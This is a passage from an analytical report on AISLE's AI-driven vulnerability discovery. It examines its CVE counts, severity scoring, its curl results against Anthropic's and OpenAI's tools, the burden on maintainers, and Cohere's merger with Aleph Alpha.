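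AISLE says it achieves the saving by giving each task to a model of suitable size and using expensive models only for work that needs them. This could plausibly save a lot of money, but it doesn't show that the saving is tenfold. The Next Web noted that nobody had independently verified the tenfold saving or the false positive rate of under 5%, and that a direct comparison with Mythos was hard because it was not on general sale.

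AISLE's other credentials don't test the four figures either. The company ranks first on a University of California, Berkeley, leaderboard, but the ranking is based on the number and variety of flaws found, not accuracy or cost. AISLE also holds security and AI-management certificates, including ISO 27001 and ISO 42001, which concern how a company runs its operations.

A prospective customer can use the two-week trial to check some of AISLE's claims. The customer's developers can count how many findings are real and how many fixes they accept, and measure how long the work takes. Missed flaws are much harder to count unless the customer already knows of some that it hasn't mentioned to AISLE.

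## What does a count of more than 500 vulnerabilities show?

The strongest evidence for AISLE's system comes from OpenSSL, the encryption library that contained the Heartbleed vulnerability. On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL's maintainers published fixes for 12 vulnerabilities, all of which had been reported by researchers at AISLE, a company of about 40 people. New vulnerabilities in OpenSSL were especially hard to find because auditors, academics and automated testing tools had examined its code for more than a decade since Heartbleed.

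### The OpenSSL flaws

Most of the 12 were minor. OpenSSL's maintainers rated ten Low, one Moderate and one High, the second-highest of their four severity levels. The most severe flaw was in code that reads CMS, a format that secure email uses for signed and encrypted messages. A malicious message could crash the program that read it, and might have let the sender run code on the machine.

Fort wrote that three of the 12 had been in the code since 1998–2000. One was older than OpenSSL, which had inherited it from an earlier library.

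Outsiders can check who reported each OpenSSL flaw, because the project's maintainers publish the names. But the maintainers credit people, including Fort, and can't tell from a report how much of the work the AI did. AISLE's staff presumably chose the target, checked the findings and dealt with the maintainers.

AISLE had also reported three flaws that OpenSSL fixed in autumn 2025. A testimonial on AISLE's website, under the name of the security technologist Bruce Schneier, puts the company's share at 13 of the 14 OpenSSL vulnerability identifiers assigned in 2025. That share is remarkable even if other people were hardly looking at OpenSSL that year.

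Finding all 12 flaws in one release doesn't mean finding every flaw in the program. By September, AISLE had listed four more OpenSSL vulnerabilities dated 7 April and another dated 9 June, each with a CVSS score of 7.5. Either its system missed these in the earlier search or newer code introduced them.

### FFmpeg and other projects

FFmpeg, free software that converts and plays video and audio, has more entries on AISLE's list than any other project. Many apps and video websites rely on it. In early August, AISLE reported 21 security issues in FFmpeg, six of which had received CVE identifiers.

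Later that month, AISLE described six more FFmpeg vulnerabilities and rated them all high or critical. The worst, with a severity score of 9.8, could let a remote sender corrupt a program's memory through a live video stream. AISLE said three of the six had been in the code for at least nine years, including one that had been there for 19.

AISLE found these flaws in what it called "less-traveled" parts of FFmpeg. Several flaws it found later are in code that reads video from 1990s computer games. Few people play these files today, which helps explain why nobody had noticed the flaws. They can still matter, because an attacker chooses which file to send, and a program that accepts any video may try to open an obscure one.

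The other well-known projects include:

- FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, where AISLE lists four flaws from August at 9.8 and three from October in the software that runs virtual machines
- Wireshark, which engineers use to inspect network traffic, and where AISLE had received 16 identifiers by mid-September
- Linux, the operating system that runs most of the world's servers
- OpenEMR, which medical practices use to keep patient records

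AISLE describes its list as flaws found in "the world's most audited code". That description fits OpenSSL, but the list also includes Ninja Forms, a WordPress add-on for building forms, and WeKan, a task board for office teams. Finding a flaw in either is useful to the people who run it, but it is a much smaller achievement than finding one in OpenSSL, and the total counts them equally.

### How the count grew

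AISLE's total more than doubled between early July and mid-November 2026.

| Date in 2026 | Total | High or critical | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early July | 261 | 115 | 67 |
| Early September | 381 | 186 | 105 |
| Mid-October | More than 500 | Not published | Not published |
| Mid-November | More than 650 | Not published | Not published |

The first row comes from the list AISLE published in July. The monthly figures are consistent with these totals. AISLE lists 43 vulnerabilities for July, 71 for August, 66 for September, 87 for October and 142 for the first ten days of November.

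FFmpeg accounts for 125 of those 142. AISLE rates 34 of them as high severity, 87 as medium and four as low. Many could only crash a program, make it hang or use up its memory. More than 20 others could leave old data from memory in an image or audio file, which might reveal private information if someone shared the file.

The monthly figures partly reflect when CVE records appeared, so the jump in November doesn't mean that AISLE suddenly became much faster at finding flaws. CIRCL's *CWE-369 Divide By Zero*, a page from Luxembourg's computer emergency centre, lists one of AISLE's finds, a flaw that can crash FFmpeg. The flaw became public on 24 October, but its CVE record did not appear until 9 November. All but four of the 125 FFmpeg identifiers also fall within a run of about 200 numbers, which suggests that somebody reserved them in one or two batches.

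The total also depends on how finely people divide the flaws. Nine of the November identifiers, CVE-2026-125064 through CVE-2026-125072, are for the same sort of mistake in nine different parts of FFmpeg. In each case, an oversized piece of input makes the program crash. Each part needed its own repair, so nine identifiers are defensible.

But other issuers count differently. CIRCL's page also has a November record from GitLab, which issues many of Wireshark's identifiers. GitLab used a single identifier for "multiple protocol dissector crashes", meaning crashes in several of the parts of Wireshark that interpret network traffic. Counted that way, the nine FFmpeg flaws might have added only one to AISLE's total.

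AISLE's history with FFmpeg suggests the same conclusion. In August, 15 of AISLE's 21 issues received no identifier. Those 15 may have been less serious, or nobody may have requested identifiers for them.

### Who issued the identifiers

AISLE advertises that it has found more than 650 vulnerabilities that others have "independently validated". Whether that is true depends largely on who issued the CVE identifiers and how carefully they checked.

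The CVE Program leaves most of this work to CVE numbering authorities (CNAs). Some software projects, including OpenSSL, curl, FreeBSD and Apache, are CNAs for their own code, so the people who know the code best decide whether a report describes a vulnerability. Other CNAs are security companies or public bodies that issue identifiers for software whose makers don't.

ENISA has recruited and supervised European CNAs since November 2025. In August 2026, it announced that AISLE and a NATO agency had become CNAs, bringing the number it supervises to 20.

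On 22 July, AISLE announced that it could issue identifiers for flaws in its own products. On 26 August, it said that it could now also issue them for flaws it discovers in other people's software, if no other CNA covers that software (AISLE, 2026).

AISLE has a possible conflict of interest because it advertises the size of its count and can now add to it by assigning identifiers itself. The programme's rules limit the problem. AISLE's *CNA Disclosure Policy* (2026) commits the company to leaving the decision on an identifier to the software's maker if the maker is a CNA. AISLE could not have assigned itself an identifier for a flaw in OpenSSL, for example.

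FFmpeg is a better test, because it supplied so much of the recent growth. The records of three FFmpeg flaws on AISLE's list, from August, October and November, are published in separate places:

- Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-75141* (2026) has the August record.
- GCVE's *CWE-297 Improper Validation of Certificate with Host Mismatch* has the October one.
- CIRCL has the November one, for the crash described above.

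The American security company VulnCheck, rather than AISLE, issued all three identifiers, even though AISLE had gained wider powers before the October and November ones were issued. In the August and October records, VulnCheck credits the discovery to Joshua Rogers of AISLE Research.

The three records support the word "independently" for these flaws, though the sample is small. "Validated" is harder to judge. VulnCheck published 9,088 records in the 180 days before CIRCL compiled its page, or about 50 a day. At that pace, its staff are unlikely to have reproduced every flaw. An identifier from VulnCheck probably means that the report was credible and the flaw was not a duplicate.

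The maintainers' response is better evidence. In the October record, VulnCheck links to three changes FFmpeg's developers made to their code. Busy volunteers would be unlikely to change a program three times for a report they thought was wrong. They may still have considered the problem an ordinary bug, since developers often fix bugs they don't think are dangerous.

"Independently validated" means different things across the list. OpenSSL's maintainers examined the flaws in their own code and decided they were vulnerabilities. For the FFmpeg flaws, another security company accepted the reports, and the developers fixed at least some of the code.

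### Severity depends on the scorer

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 using a fixed set of questions, including whether an attacker can reach the flaw over a network, whether a victim has to open something first, and how much damage a successful attack would do. AISLE's policy uses the usual bands, in which 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or more is critical.

Two versions of CVSS are in common use, and they can produce different scores for the same flaw. Four FFmpeg flaws show how AISLE deals with this:

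| Flaw | Possible result | CVSS 4.0 | CVSS 3.1 | Score on AISLE's list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-64834 | Program hangs | 8.7 | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| CVE-2026-64835 | Memory corruption | 8.7 | 8.8 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-75141 | Memory corruption | 8.5 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
| CVE-2026-107660 | Attacker intercepts a stream | 6.3 | 4.8 | 6.3 |

The two scores for the first three flaws come from AISLE's page on each flaw, the first of which is *CVE-2026-64834*. The scores for the fourth come from GCVE.

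AISLE's list has the higher score in all four cases. Its policy is to use version 4.0 and fall back on version 3.1, which would explain three of them but not CVE-2026-64835, where AISLE used the version 3.1 score, which was higher. The choice did not move any of the four into a higher severity band, and the difference for CVE-2026-64835 is tiny. But AISLE's flaws will tend to look more severe to a reader who compares its list with one that uses only version 3.1.

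Maintainers can disagree with a CVSS score by much more than that. AISLE lists CVE-2026-80230, a flaw in curl, at 7.4, which is high, but curl's maintainers rated it Low. Under some conditions, the flaw could cause curl to skip pinning, a check that lets a program communicate with a server only if the server has one particular key.

Both ratings can be reasonable. A CVSS score mostly reflects what an attacker could do once the necessary conditions are met. Maintainers also know how rare those conditions are, and curl's maintainers may have thought very few users combine the settings that expose this flaw. A company that depends on pinning in that setup should give more weight to the 7.4 score.

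curl's maintainers don't assign CVSS scores at all, so somebody else has to supply them, sometimes weeks later. In early July, AISLE listed six new curl flaws without scores. By November it had scores for all six, ranging from 7.3 to 9.8. That added six to its tally of high and critical vulnerabilities, although AISLE had found nothing new.

Anthropic has had similar disagreements over flaws that its own models find. An entry in its public ledger, *ANT-2026-TJ0ZJHM6 · ffmpeg/ffmpeg*, describes a flaw in which FFmpeg reads one byte of memory that it shouldn't. Anthropic's model Claude rated the flaw critical, while an outside security firm rated it medium. The entry had no rating from the maintainers.

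AISLE classed 49% of the flaws it had found as high or critical in September, up from 44% in July. Different people assigned the scores, using different versions of CVSS, so the rise of five percentage points is weak evidence that AISLE's system had started to find more dangerous flaws. Among the new FFmpeg flaws in November, the share was 27%.

### The Berkeley leaderboard

On the Berkeley leaderboard, as AISLE displays it, AISLE has 514 findings. The next four AI security products, which AISLE doesn't name, have 267, 208, 197 and 171. AISLE says it also ranks first in the two other categories, breadth and reach.

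The volume category counts CVEs, according to AISLE, so it has the same weaknesses as AISLE's own total. AISLE's count of 514 is well below the 650 it claims on the same page. The leaderboard may be out of date, or Berkeley's researchers may leave out some entries. AISLE still has nearly twice as many as the next product, and small differences in counting are unlikely to explain that lead.

However, a ranking of published flaws favours companies that publish quickly. Epoch AI (2026), a research group that tracks trends in AI, points out that public records omit vulnerabilities that have been discovered but not yet disclosed. It cites Project Glasswing, in which Anthropic uses its models to search important software for flaws. Anthropic says the project has identified more than 10,000 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities. If even a tenth of those were real and eventually received identifiers,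 Anthropic's count would exceed AISLE's.

The leaderboard is good evidence that AISLE has had more flaws published than its listed competitors. It is weaker evidence that AISLE's system is better at finding flaws, because a company can also rank higher by spending more on computing or by choosing programs that few people have searched.

### 500 out of 100,000

*2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that CNAs had published more than 100,000 CVEs in 2026 by mid-November. AISLE's 500 would be about half a percent of that, and 650 about two-thirds of a percent. Both percentages are slightly too high because AISLE's total includes some flaws from 2025.

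More than 500 vulnerabilities is a lot for a company as small as AISLE to find, but it is a tiny part of what security teams had to deal with that year.

AI is only part of the reason the yearly total is so high. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that the number of vulnerabilities was already accelerating before AI tools became good at finding them. The entries also vary in quality. To avoid what it calls "noisy submissions", Epoch AI counts only vulnerabilities reported by 21 notable organisations, such as Microsoft, Linux, Apache and OpenSSL. VulnCheck is not one of the 21, so the three FFmpeg flaws whose records name it as issuer would not count.

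The share of recorded vulnerabilities that attackers use has stayed near 1.4%, according to a November report by the French technology site Clubic. If that rate applied to AISLE's list, attackers would use about seven of the first 500.

The average may not apply, though. Attackers have more reason to study OpenSSL than a little-known task board, which would push the number up. But AISLE tells maintainers about a flaw before the public, so a fix often exists by the time attackers hear of it. US officials assessed the October and November FFmpeg flaws described above within hours of each one's publication and recorded no known exploitation of either.

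Searching for flaws is still useful even if attackers exploit few of them, because nobody can reliably tell in advance which seven of 500 they will choose, and one flaw like Heartbleed can do more harm than hundreds of minor ones. But the total number of flaws found is a poor measure of how much harm AISLE has prevented. A better measure would be the number of serious flaws that attackers would otherwise have found first, but nobody knows that number.

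### Finding and fixing

Finding a vulnerability can leave users worse off if nobody fixes it, because publishing it also informs attackers. At a July meeting about AI, people who work on the CVE Program stressed that the ability to fix flaws has to keep up with discovery, according to the program's *CVE AI Conference Meeting Notes July2026* (2026). They also said that open-source maintainers with few resources were taking on a lot of extra work, and called on organisations that depend on the software to contribute money, expertise and patches.

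Anthropic's ledger shows how large the gap between reported and fixed flaws can become. A critical review of the ledger by VulnCheck, which Infosecurity Magazine covered in November, counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to maintainers. About 4% of these were marked as fixed.

The true share of flaws fixed may be higher. Some of the reports were probably recent, and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without telling the person who reported it. VulnCheck also sells information about vulnerabilities, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. But most of the flaws would still be open even if maintainers had fixed five times as many as the ledger shows.

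AISLE's list gives a score and a short description for each flaw but doesn't record whether a fix exists, so an outsider can't work out a comparable percentage. But in a separate report, AISLE said that developers had patched all 21 of the FFmpeg issues it described in early August, and it linked to the changes. AISLE also sometimes saves maintainers work by writing the patch itself, as the OpenSSL release showed.

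Some of those fixes have reached ordinary users. On 3 September, the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used version of Linux, released an update that fixed several FFmpeg flaws from AISLE's July list, according to GCVE's *usn-8716-1* (2026). The update came between one and two months after AISLE listed the flaws.

AISLE also puts some pressure on maintainers. Its policy gives them 90 days to fix most flaws and 60 days for critical ones, and it may grant extensions up to 120 days. After that it publishes the details, even if the maintainers have not replied. Such deadlines are common because some software makers would otherwise ignore reports for years. A company with a paid security team can meet them more easily than volunteers who receive dozens of reports at once.

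Fixes can lag behind the disclosure of flaws. FFmpeg's developers had fixed the October flaw in version 9.0.2, but VulnCheck's November record of a crash in FFmpeg listed every version up to and including 9.0.2 as affected. Users who had installed the October fix therefore still had the newer flaw.

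## Did AISLE do better than Anthropic's and OpenAI's tools on curl?

AISLE did better by number of confirmed vulnerabilities. It had found 35 in curl by mid-October 2026, more than any other organisation or person in the project's history. But an Anthropic tool found the only curl flaw since 2023 that the maintainers rated High, and nobody has run the competing products under equal conditions.

curl is still the best public place to make the comparison, because its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, writes about the results in detail, including the reports his team rejected.

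### System over model

AISLE calls its position "System over Model". Finding a vulnerability takes several steps, and AISLE argues that a group of AI agents, each with a model suited to its task, does better than one powerful model doing everything. AISLE (2026) wrote in June that AI's cybersecurity ability is "jagged", meaning that a small model can beat a much larger and more expensive one on a well-defined task. If that is right, most of the difficulty is in the engineering around the model, and a company with no leading model of its own can compete with Anthropic and OpenAI.

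The argument suits what AISLE sells, because its customers on isolated networks have to do without the leading commercial models.

The curl results don't show whether the system matters more than the model, though good tools and checks plausibly improve what a model can do. A fair test would put one model into two different systems, then two models into one system, and see which change made more difference. The curl results didn't come from such a test, and AISLE's post about its best-known curl result doesn't name the models its system used, which could have included Anthropic's or OpenAI's.

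The rival tools also combined models with other software. In the first Mythos scan of curl, several AI agents read files in parallel, and the main session rechecked every suspected flaw against the source code. OpenAI's Codex Security and Anthropic's OSS Scanner are products built around models. So the results compare whole products, each with its own model, software and operators.

### One vulnerability from Mythos

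AISLE had been working on curl for months before Mythos arrived. It credits its platform with five CVEs and 24 proposed code changes from the last months of curl's bug bounty, which paid outsiders for finding flaws. The bounty ended because too many people were submitting worthless reports written by AI. Stenberg's slides for an October talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), give the end date as 1 February 2026. That same month, curl's developers began using AISLE's system themselves.

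Anthropic offered Mythos to selected open-source projects through the Linux Foundation. Stenberg signed up, but access was delayed for weeks, and he eventually let someone who already had it run the scan for him. He has not named that person.

The report, dated 6 May, listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the curl security team spent several hours on them and agreed with one, which it rated Low. Three were false alarms about behaviour that curl's documentation already explains, and the last was a bug but not a vulnerability. The report also described about twenty other bugs, with hardly any false alarms.

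Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing". He saw no evidence that it found more advanced flaws than earlier tools had. He also pointed out that the easier bugs were gone by the time Mythos started, which is a good reason not to read too much into the count. AISLE's system, Codex Security and a third AI tool, Zeropath, had already examined the code, and their findings had led to 200 to 300 fixes in eight to ten months.

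On a page about its work for curl, AISLE contrasts this single CVE with 17 of its own. But that CVE came from one scan, whereas AISLE searched repeatedly for about a year to find its 17.

### The June release

Stenberg's post about Mythos prompted many other researchers to examine curl. On 24 June the project released fixes for 18 vulnerabilities, a record at the time. AISLE had reported six of them. By AISLE's count, the next-highest AI security company had reported three, and researchers using Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had reported one each.

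That accounts for 11 flaws and leaves seven whose finders AISLE doesn't describe. Some of those people may have used Anthropic's or OpenAI's models without mentioning it. In an October post collected in *All posts by Daniel Stenberg*, the curl founder wrote that all of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months had involved AI to some extent. The count of one each for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models is therefore a minimum.

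SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* counted four Medium-severity and 14 Low-severity flaws fixed in the release. AISLE found the 25-year-old flaw, which could let someone get around an authentication check. Stenberg's *Release presentation* lists another of the six flaws AISLE found, a memory error in code that handles logins, as Medium. AISLE's platform wrote the fixes for three of the six.

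### Zero from Mythos, 29 from AISLE

curl's maintainers closed their reporting form for July to get some rest. Late August was quiet too. On the 23rd, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 23, 2026*, one of his weekly emails, wrote that the team had confirmed no new vulnerabilities since the week before.

The next day he posted on the social network Mastodon that only three CVEs were waiting for the next release. He wrote that Mythos could not find any more and that Codex Security showed an empty list. AISLE then ran its system on curl. On 25 August Stenberg posted a score of 0 for Mythos and 29 for AISLE.

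The maintainers accepted six of AISLE's reports as vulnerabilities within days (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*) and fixed all six in the 2 September release. One was a memory error, and the others concerned cookies or the way curl checks and reuses secure connections. curl's own list, *CVEs*, rates all six as Low severity. The release also fixed one Medium-severity flaw.

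One strength of this comparison, as Fort points out, is that Stenberg published the zero result before AISLE ran its system, so AISLE could not have looked for a weak baseline afterwards. The systems also searched code in current use, rather than a benchmark whose answers a model might have seen in training, and curl's maintainers decided which reports counted.

But the zero is weaker evidence for AISLE than Fort's headline suggests. Stenberg wrote that Mythos couldn't find any *more*, which suggests that people had already run it on curl and that the maintainers had dealt with what it found. If so, AISLE was searching code from which the team had already removed the flaws that Mythos and Codex Security were good at finding. A different tool would then have a decent chance of finding something new, even if it were no better overall. To tell whether AISLE's system is better or just benefited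 from going second, someone would also have to run it until it found nothing and then try Mythos.

A smaller problem is that the dates seem to conflict. Stenberg posted the figure of 29 on 25 August, but by Fort's account AISLE reported three of the six accepted flaws on the 26th and 27th. AISLE may have described those three to Stenberg before filing them formally. If not, the six came from a batch larger than 29.

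Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that the same thing was happening in Linux and that he had "no idea what Aisle is doing differently". His remark carries some weight because he sees a great many bug reports, but he gave no numbers.

### The two 24s in October

AISLE says Stenberg asked it to audit curl because of these results. The curl project published the audit report on 14 October, the same day it released curl 8.23.0. Cohere announced the purchase one day later.

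The number 24 appears twice in accounts of that day, with different meanings:

- The curl release fixed 24 vulnerabilities. AISLE had found 18 of them, and other people had found six.
- AISLE's audit produced 24 CVEs. The release contained 18 of them, and six were not in it.

AISLE doesn't identify the audit's other six on its page about curl. They may be the six from September, because Stenberg wrote on 16 October that the report covered AISLE's work over the past year. The totals fit this reading, since five CVEs from the bounty period, six in June, six in September and 18 in October add up to 35. But AISLE says the audit started after the September finds. If so, the other six may have been waiting for a later release.

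AISLE's share of curl's published vulnerabilities grew with each of the three releases:

| curl release in 2026 | Vulnerabilities published | Found by AISLE | AISLE's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 June | 18 | 6 | 33% |
| 2 September | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 14 October | 24 | 18 | 75% |

In *A curl audit by Aisle*, Stenberg (2026) confirmed the total of 35 and wrote that the project had "nothing but positive experiences" with AISLE. He praised its detailed and accurate findings, "backed up by a team of skilled humans".

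Some of AISLE's apparent advantage may come from having experts who know curl well, rather than from a better system. Stenberg wrote that several AISLE engineers had spent "a lot of time and energy" on curl over the year. According to his weekly email of 25 September, one of them, Joshua Rogers, had written the fourth-highest number of changes to curl so far in 2026. As with OpenSSL, an outsider can't tell how much of the work the engineers did themselves, or how many weak findings they threw away before filing the rest.

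AISLE's staff also sent the project reports of 160 problems that they did not claim were vulnerabilities, many with fixes attached. Stenberg wrote that most were genuine and that the team would choose which ones to fix, in no hurry. On its page about curl, AISLE describes all 160 as valid and fixed.

Stenberg has reason to favor AISLE, which gives his project a lot of help and whose staff he has called friends. But the counts are public, and he had been willing to say Anthropic's claims about Mythos were overstated while thanking the company for the scan.

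### The most serious flaw came from Anthropic

On 15 September, while AISLE was still sending reports to curl, Luna Tong at Anthropic reported a worse flaw than any of AISLE's 35. The flaw, a memory error, could let a malicious server run code on a computer that connected to it. Tong found it with OSS Scanner, a new Anthropic service that searches important open-source projects for vulnerabilities.

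Stenberg called it one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl in a long time. His team rated it High, the second-highest of curl's four severity levels. They didn't give it the top rating because an attack would need many unlikely conditions and would most likely only crash the program. The maintainers still brought the October release forward by two weeks to fix it. Stenberg (2026) noted in *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* that they had published only two other High flaws since 2021, the later one from 2023.

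AISLE had scanned all of curl about three weeks before Tong's report. If the flaw was already there, AISLE's system either missed it or found it but no one had reported it yet. In October's release, AISLE had many more CVEs than Anthropic, but the most important of the 24 fixes was for the flaw Anthropic found.

Tong's discovery also gives some support to AISLE's general argument. Another Anthropic tool, OSS Scanner, found a serious flaw three weeks after Mythos had run out of findings, and the setup around the model may be the reason. But OSS Scanner may also have used a newer model, or Tong may have done much of the work. Stenberg did not think Anthropic had officially said which model OSS Scanner runs.

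### 45 reports from OSS Scanner

At the end of October, the curl maintainer Max Dymond signed the project up for regular scans by Anthropic's OSS Scanner. The first results came on 5 November, in an automated email reporting 45 vulnerabilities. The tool had rated one Medium and 44 Low. It listed another 23 findings as ordinary bugs, which the maintainers had not yet examined when Stenberg wrote about the scan two weeks later.

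The maintainers agreed with only five of the 45, as Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, reported:

| Maintainers' verdict | Reports | Share of the 45 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated Low | 5 | 11% |
| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

The wrong report had the problem backwards. Its suggested repair would have created the very vulnerability that it warned about.

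Stenberg still considered the reports high quality, because 41 of them pointed to something that needed fixing. But he complained that far too many bugs were reported as vulnerabilities. About 43% of the vulnerability reports curl received earlier in the year had turned out to be ordinary bugs, and the share in this batch was roughly twice as high. Many of the problems were also theoretical, in that no user had ever run into them.

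### Why 21% and 11% can't be compared

The maintainers had accepted six of AISLE's 29 reports (21%) by the September release. They accepted five of Anthropic's 45 (11%). They judged the two batches in different circumstances, so these rates don't show that AISLE's system is about twice as good at telling vulnerabilities from bugs.

Most importantly, curl's maintainers had raised their standard in the autumn, when they started to classify more far-fetched problems as bugs instead of Low-severity vulnerabilities. This could explain the whole gap. If they had accepted just four of the 36 bugs as vulnerabilities under the older standard, OSS Scanner would have had nine vulnerabilities out of 45, or 20%.

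The count of six was also early. The team paused its reviews a few days before the September release, then returned to a long queue. Stenberg wrote on 5 September that most of the queue came from AISLE and that some of the queued reports described real vulnerabilities. AISLE later treated the six as final and described the rest of the 29 as ordinary bugs, apart from one false alarm. Both can be right if the vulnerabilities in the queue came from newer AISLE reports, but the published accounts don't show whether they did.

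The code had also changed between the two scans. The maintainers had fixed the 24 vulnerabilities in the October release and well over a hundred other bugs, many of which AISLE had reported. So OSS Scanner had fewer real vulnerabilities left to find, and scans of cleaner code tend to produce a higher proportion of trivial findings.

The share of reports that describe any real problem depends less on where the maintainers draw the line between a bug and a vulnerability. AISLE says 28 of its 29 reports (97%) did. For OSS Scanner, the figure is 41 of 45 (91%). The two products look much more alike on this measure, and their reports are far more reliable than the invented ones that led curl to end its bug bounty.

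### What nobody held constant

Stenberg and Fort refer to "Mythos" without a version number. Anthropic may have changed the model between May and August, and it is unclear from the accounts whether the August scan used the same method as the May one.

The computing budgets are also unknown. AISLE claimed in June that its system could outperform the leading models "at a fraction of the cost", but gave no figures for curl. The result of 29 reports to zero would be weak evidence of which product is better if AISLE spent ten times as much on its August search as anyone spent on Mythos, but remarkable if it spent a tenth as much.

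The people running the tools also had different skills and motives. AISLE's system was run by its engineers, who had known curl's code for most of a year, while an unnamed volunteer ran the May scan with Mythos. After its best-known rival publicly scored zero, AISLE had good reason to put its best people and plenty of computing into the next attempt. It probably wouldn't have published a blog post if it had found nothing.

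A fairer trial would give each team the same version of curl, the same budget and the same deadline, and have the maintainers judge the reports without knowing who sent them. That would be a lot of extra work for the maintainers, who were already short of time.

### What the reports cost the maintainers

AISLE says curl has one full-time team member, Stenberg, who gets help from volunteers. Stenberg wrote in his October slides that assessing a report takes "hours to days". Once the team has confirmed a flaw, fixing it is usually quick.

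*curl up 2026 summary* (2026), from May, put security reports at more than one a day, about double the 2025 rate. In late October, Stenberg wrote that about ten a day had come in over a weekend and the following days, and that he had spent most of the week sorting them. Even at two hours each, ten a day would be full-time work for two and a half people.

Better AI has not solved this problem. Invented reports had practically disappeared by spring 2026, but maintainers could dismiss those fairly quickly. An accurate report about an obscure combination of settings takes much longer to assess. Such reports also often run to hundreds of lines, and several people may send the same finding because they use the same tools.

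Stenberg's slides include an example from Contrast Security, which sells security software. An AI scan of a 1.8-million-line program cost $315 in fees and produced 3,560 findings. Reviewing them at half an hour each would cost $128,000 in labour.

AISLE both adds to the workload of curl's maintainers and reduces it. Its reports made up most of curl's queue in early September, and the 18 vulnerabilities in October each needed a review, a fix and a public advisory. But its engineers wrote many of the fixes and dozens of other changes. They did not write every fix. For one flaw that could expose login details, curl's *vuln 8.8.0*, a data file on vulnerabilities in one older version, lists Rogers as the finder and Stenberg as the developer who fixed it.

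AISLE's page about curl lists staying secure "without adding headcount" as one of the benefits for the project. But on 20 October, six days after the audit came out, Stenberg wrote in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that all the key maintainers felt overloaded and "brought to the brink" by the flood of reports. He meant reports from everyone, not AISLE in particular.

In response, the project has required researchers since 26 October to submit Low and Medium vulnerabilities publicly, so that anyone can help to assess and fix them. Only High and Critical ones stay private until a fix is out. Stenberg acknowledged that attackers would get slightly more time to exploit the less severe flaws, but he saw no way to avoid that.

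He had also considered ignoring Low flaws. But if curl refuses to issue an identifier for a real vulnerability, the CVE Program's appeals process allows someone else to issue one. The maintainers chose instead to reject more of the far-fetched claims, and OSS Scanner's 45 reports were among the first judged by this stricter standard. Eleven bugs from that batch were still unfixed on 18 November. Stenberg wrote that curl might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed so trivial.

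## What company is Cohere forming with Aleph Alpha?

Cohere is combining with Aleph Alpha, a German AI developer, to form one company that will keep the Cohere name and have headquarters in Toronto and Berlin. The two companies describe the deal as a merger, but Cohere's shareholders are due to own about 90% of the combined company, so in practice Cohere is buying Aleph Alpha. The merger had probably not closed when Cohere announced that it had completed the AISLE purchase on 13 November 2026, although Cohere counted the merger as completed that day.

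### Aleph Alpha before the deal

Aleph Alpha started in Heidelberg in 2019, the same year as Cohere, and became Germany's main hope for developing its own language models. In late 2023 it announced more than $500 million in funding from the Schwarz Group, Bosch Ventures, SAP, HPE and others. Only part of that bought shares, and the rest consisted of research, business and licensing commitments, according to the technology news site The Decoder. Aleph Alpha therefore had less money for training models than the announced total.

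In September 2024, Aleph Alpha stopped competing to build ever-larger models and turned to software that helps organisations use AI, as the Chinese finance site CFi.CN described in *Cohere合并Aleph Alpha角逐企业安全可信AI市场* (2026). CFi.CN also put the company's 2023 revenue at less than €1 million. That figure predates the change, so it may badly understate current sales, but it shows how little Aleph Alpha was earning when it announced its largest funding round.

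Aleph Alpha still builds some models. It developed specialised ones for European companies and public institutions, including a suite called PhariaAI, according to *Why Cohere is merging with Aleph Alpha*. In early October 2026 it released Kolibri, a language model for public administration and industry, the news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026).

The Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chain Lidl, is a shareholder in Aleph Alpha and the lead investor in Cohere's latest funding round. Its cloud service, STACKIT, will host some of the combined company's products. CFi.CN reported that the group was building a German data centre with room for 100,000 AI chips. The group could therefore earn money from the combined company as both an owner and a supplier, and some of what it invests may come back as payments for computing.

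### From the April plan to the September contract

The deal builds on earlier cooperation between the two governments. On 14 February 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI cooperation in Munich and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026).

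Ten weeks later, on 24 April, both ministers attended the event in Berlin where Cohere and Aleph Alpha announced plans to combine. The plan still needed approval from shareholders and authorities, according to *Sovereign AI for the World* (2026), a press release from Schwarz Digits, the Schwarz Group's technology arm.

The final contract took almost five months. In late August, the German news service Tagesspiegel Background reported that the companies would soon finalise the combination (summarised in *Bericht: Aleph-Alpha-Fusion mit Cohere kurz vor Abschluss*, 2026). On 16 September, Gomez announced at the ALL IN conference in Montréal that the companies had signed a definitive agreement (BetaKit, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*, 2026).

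Under the agreement, the combined company will have more than 1,000 employees in Europe and North America. Cohere had a little over 800 in mid-November, which suggests that Aleph Alpha will add about 200. Aleph Alpha's Heidelberg office will become a research centre.

When the deal closes, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, Ilhan Scheer, will become chief operating officer of the combined company. Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, will become chief research officer.

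### Who will own it

Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. The German newspaper Handelsblatt and the Financial Times both put the combined company's value at about US$20 billion in April.

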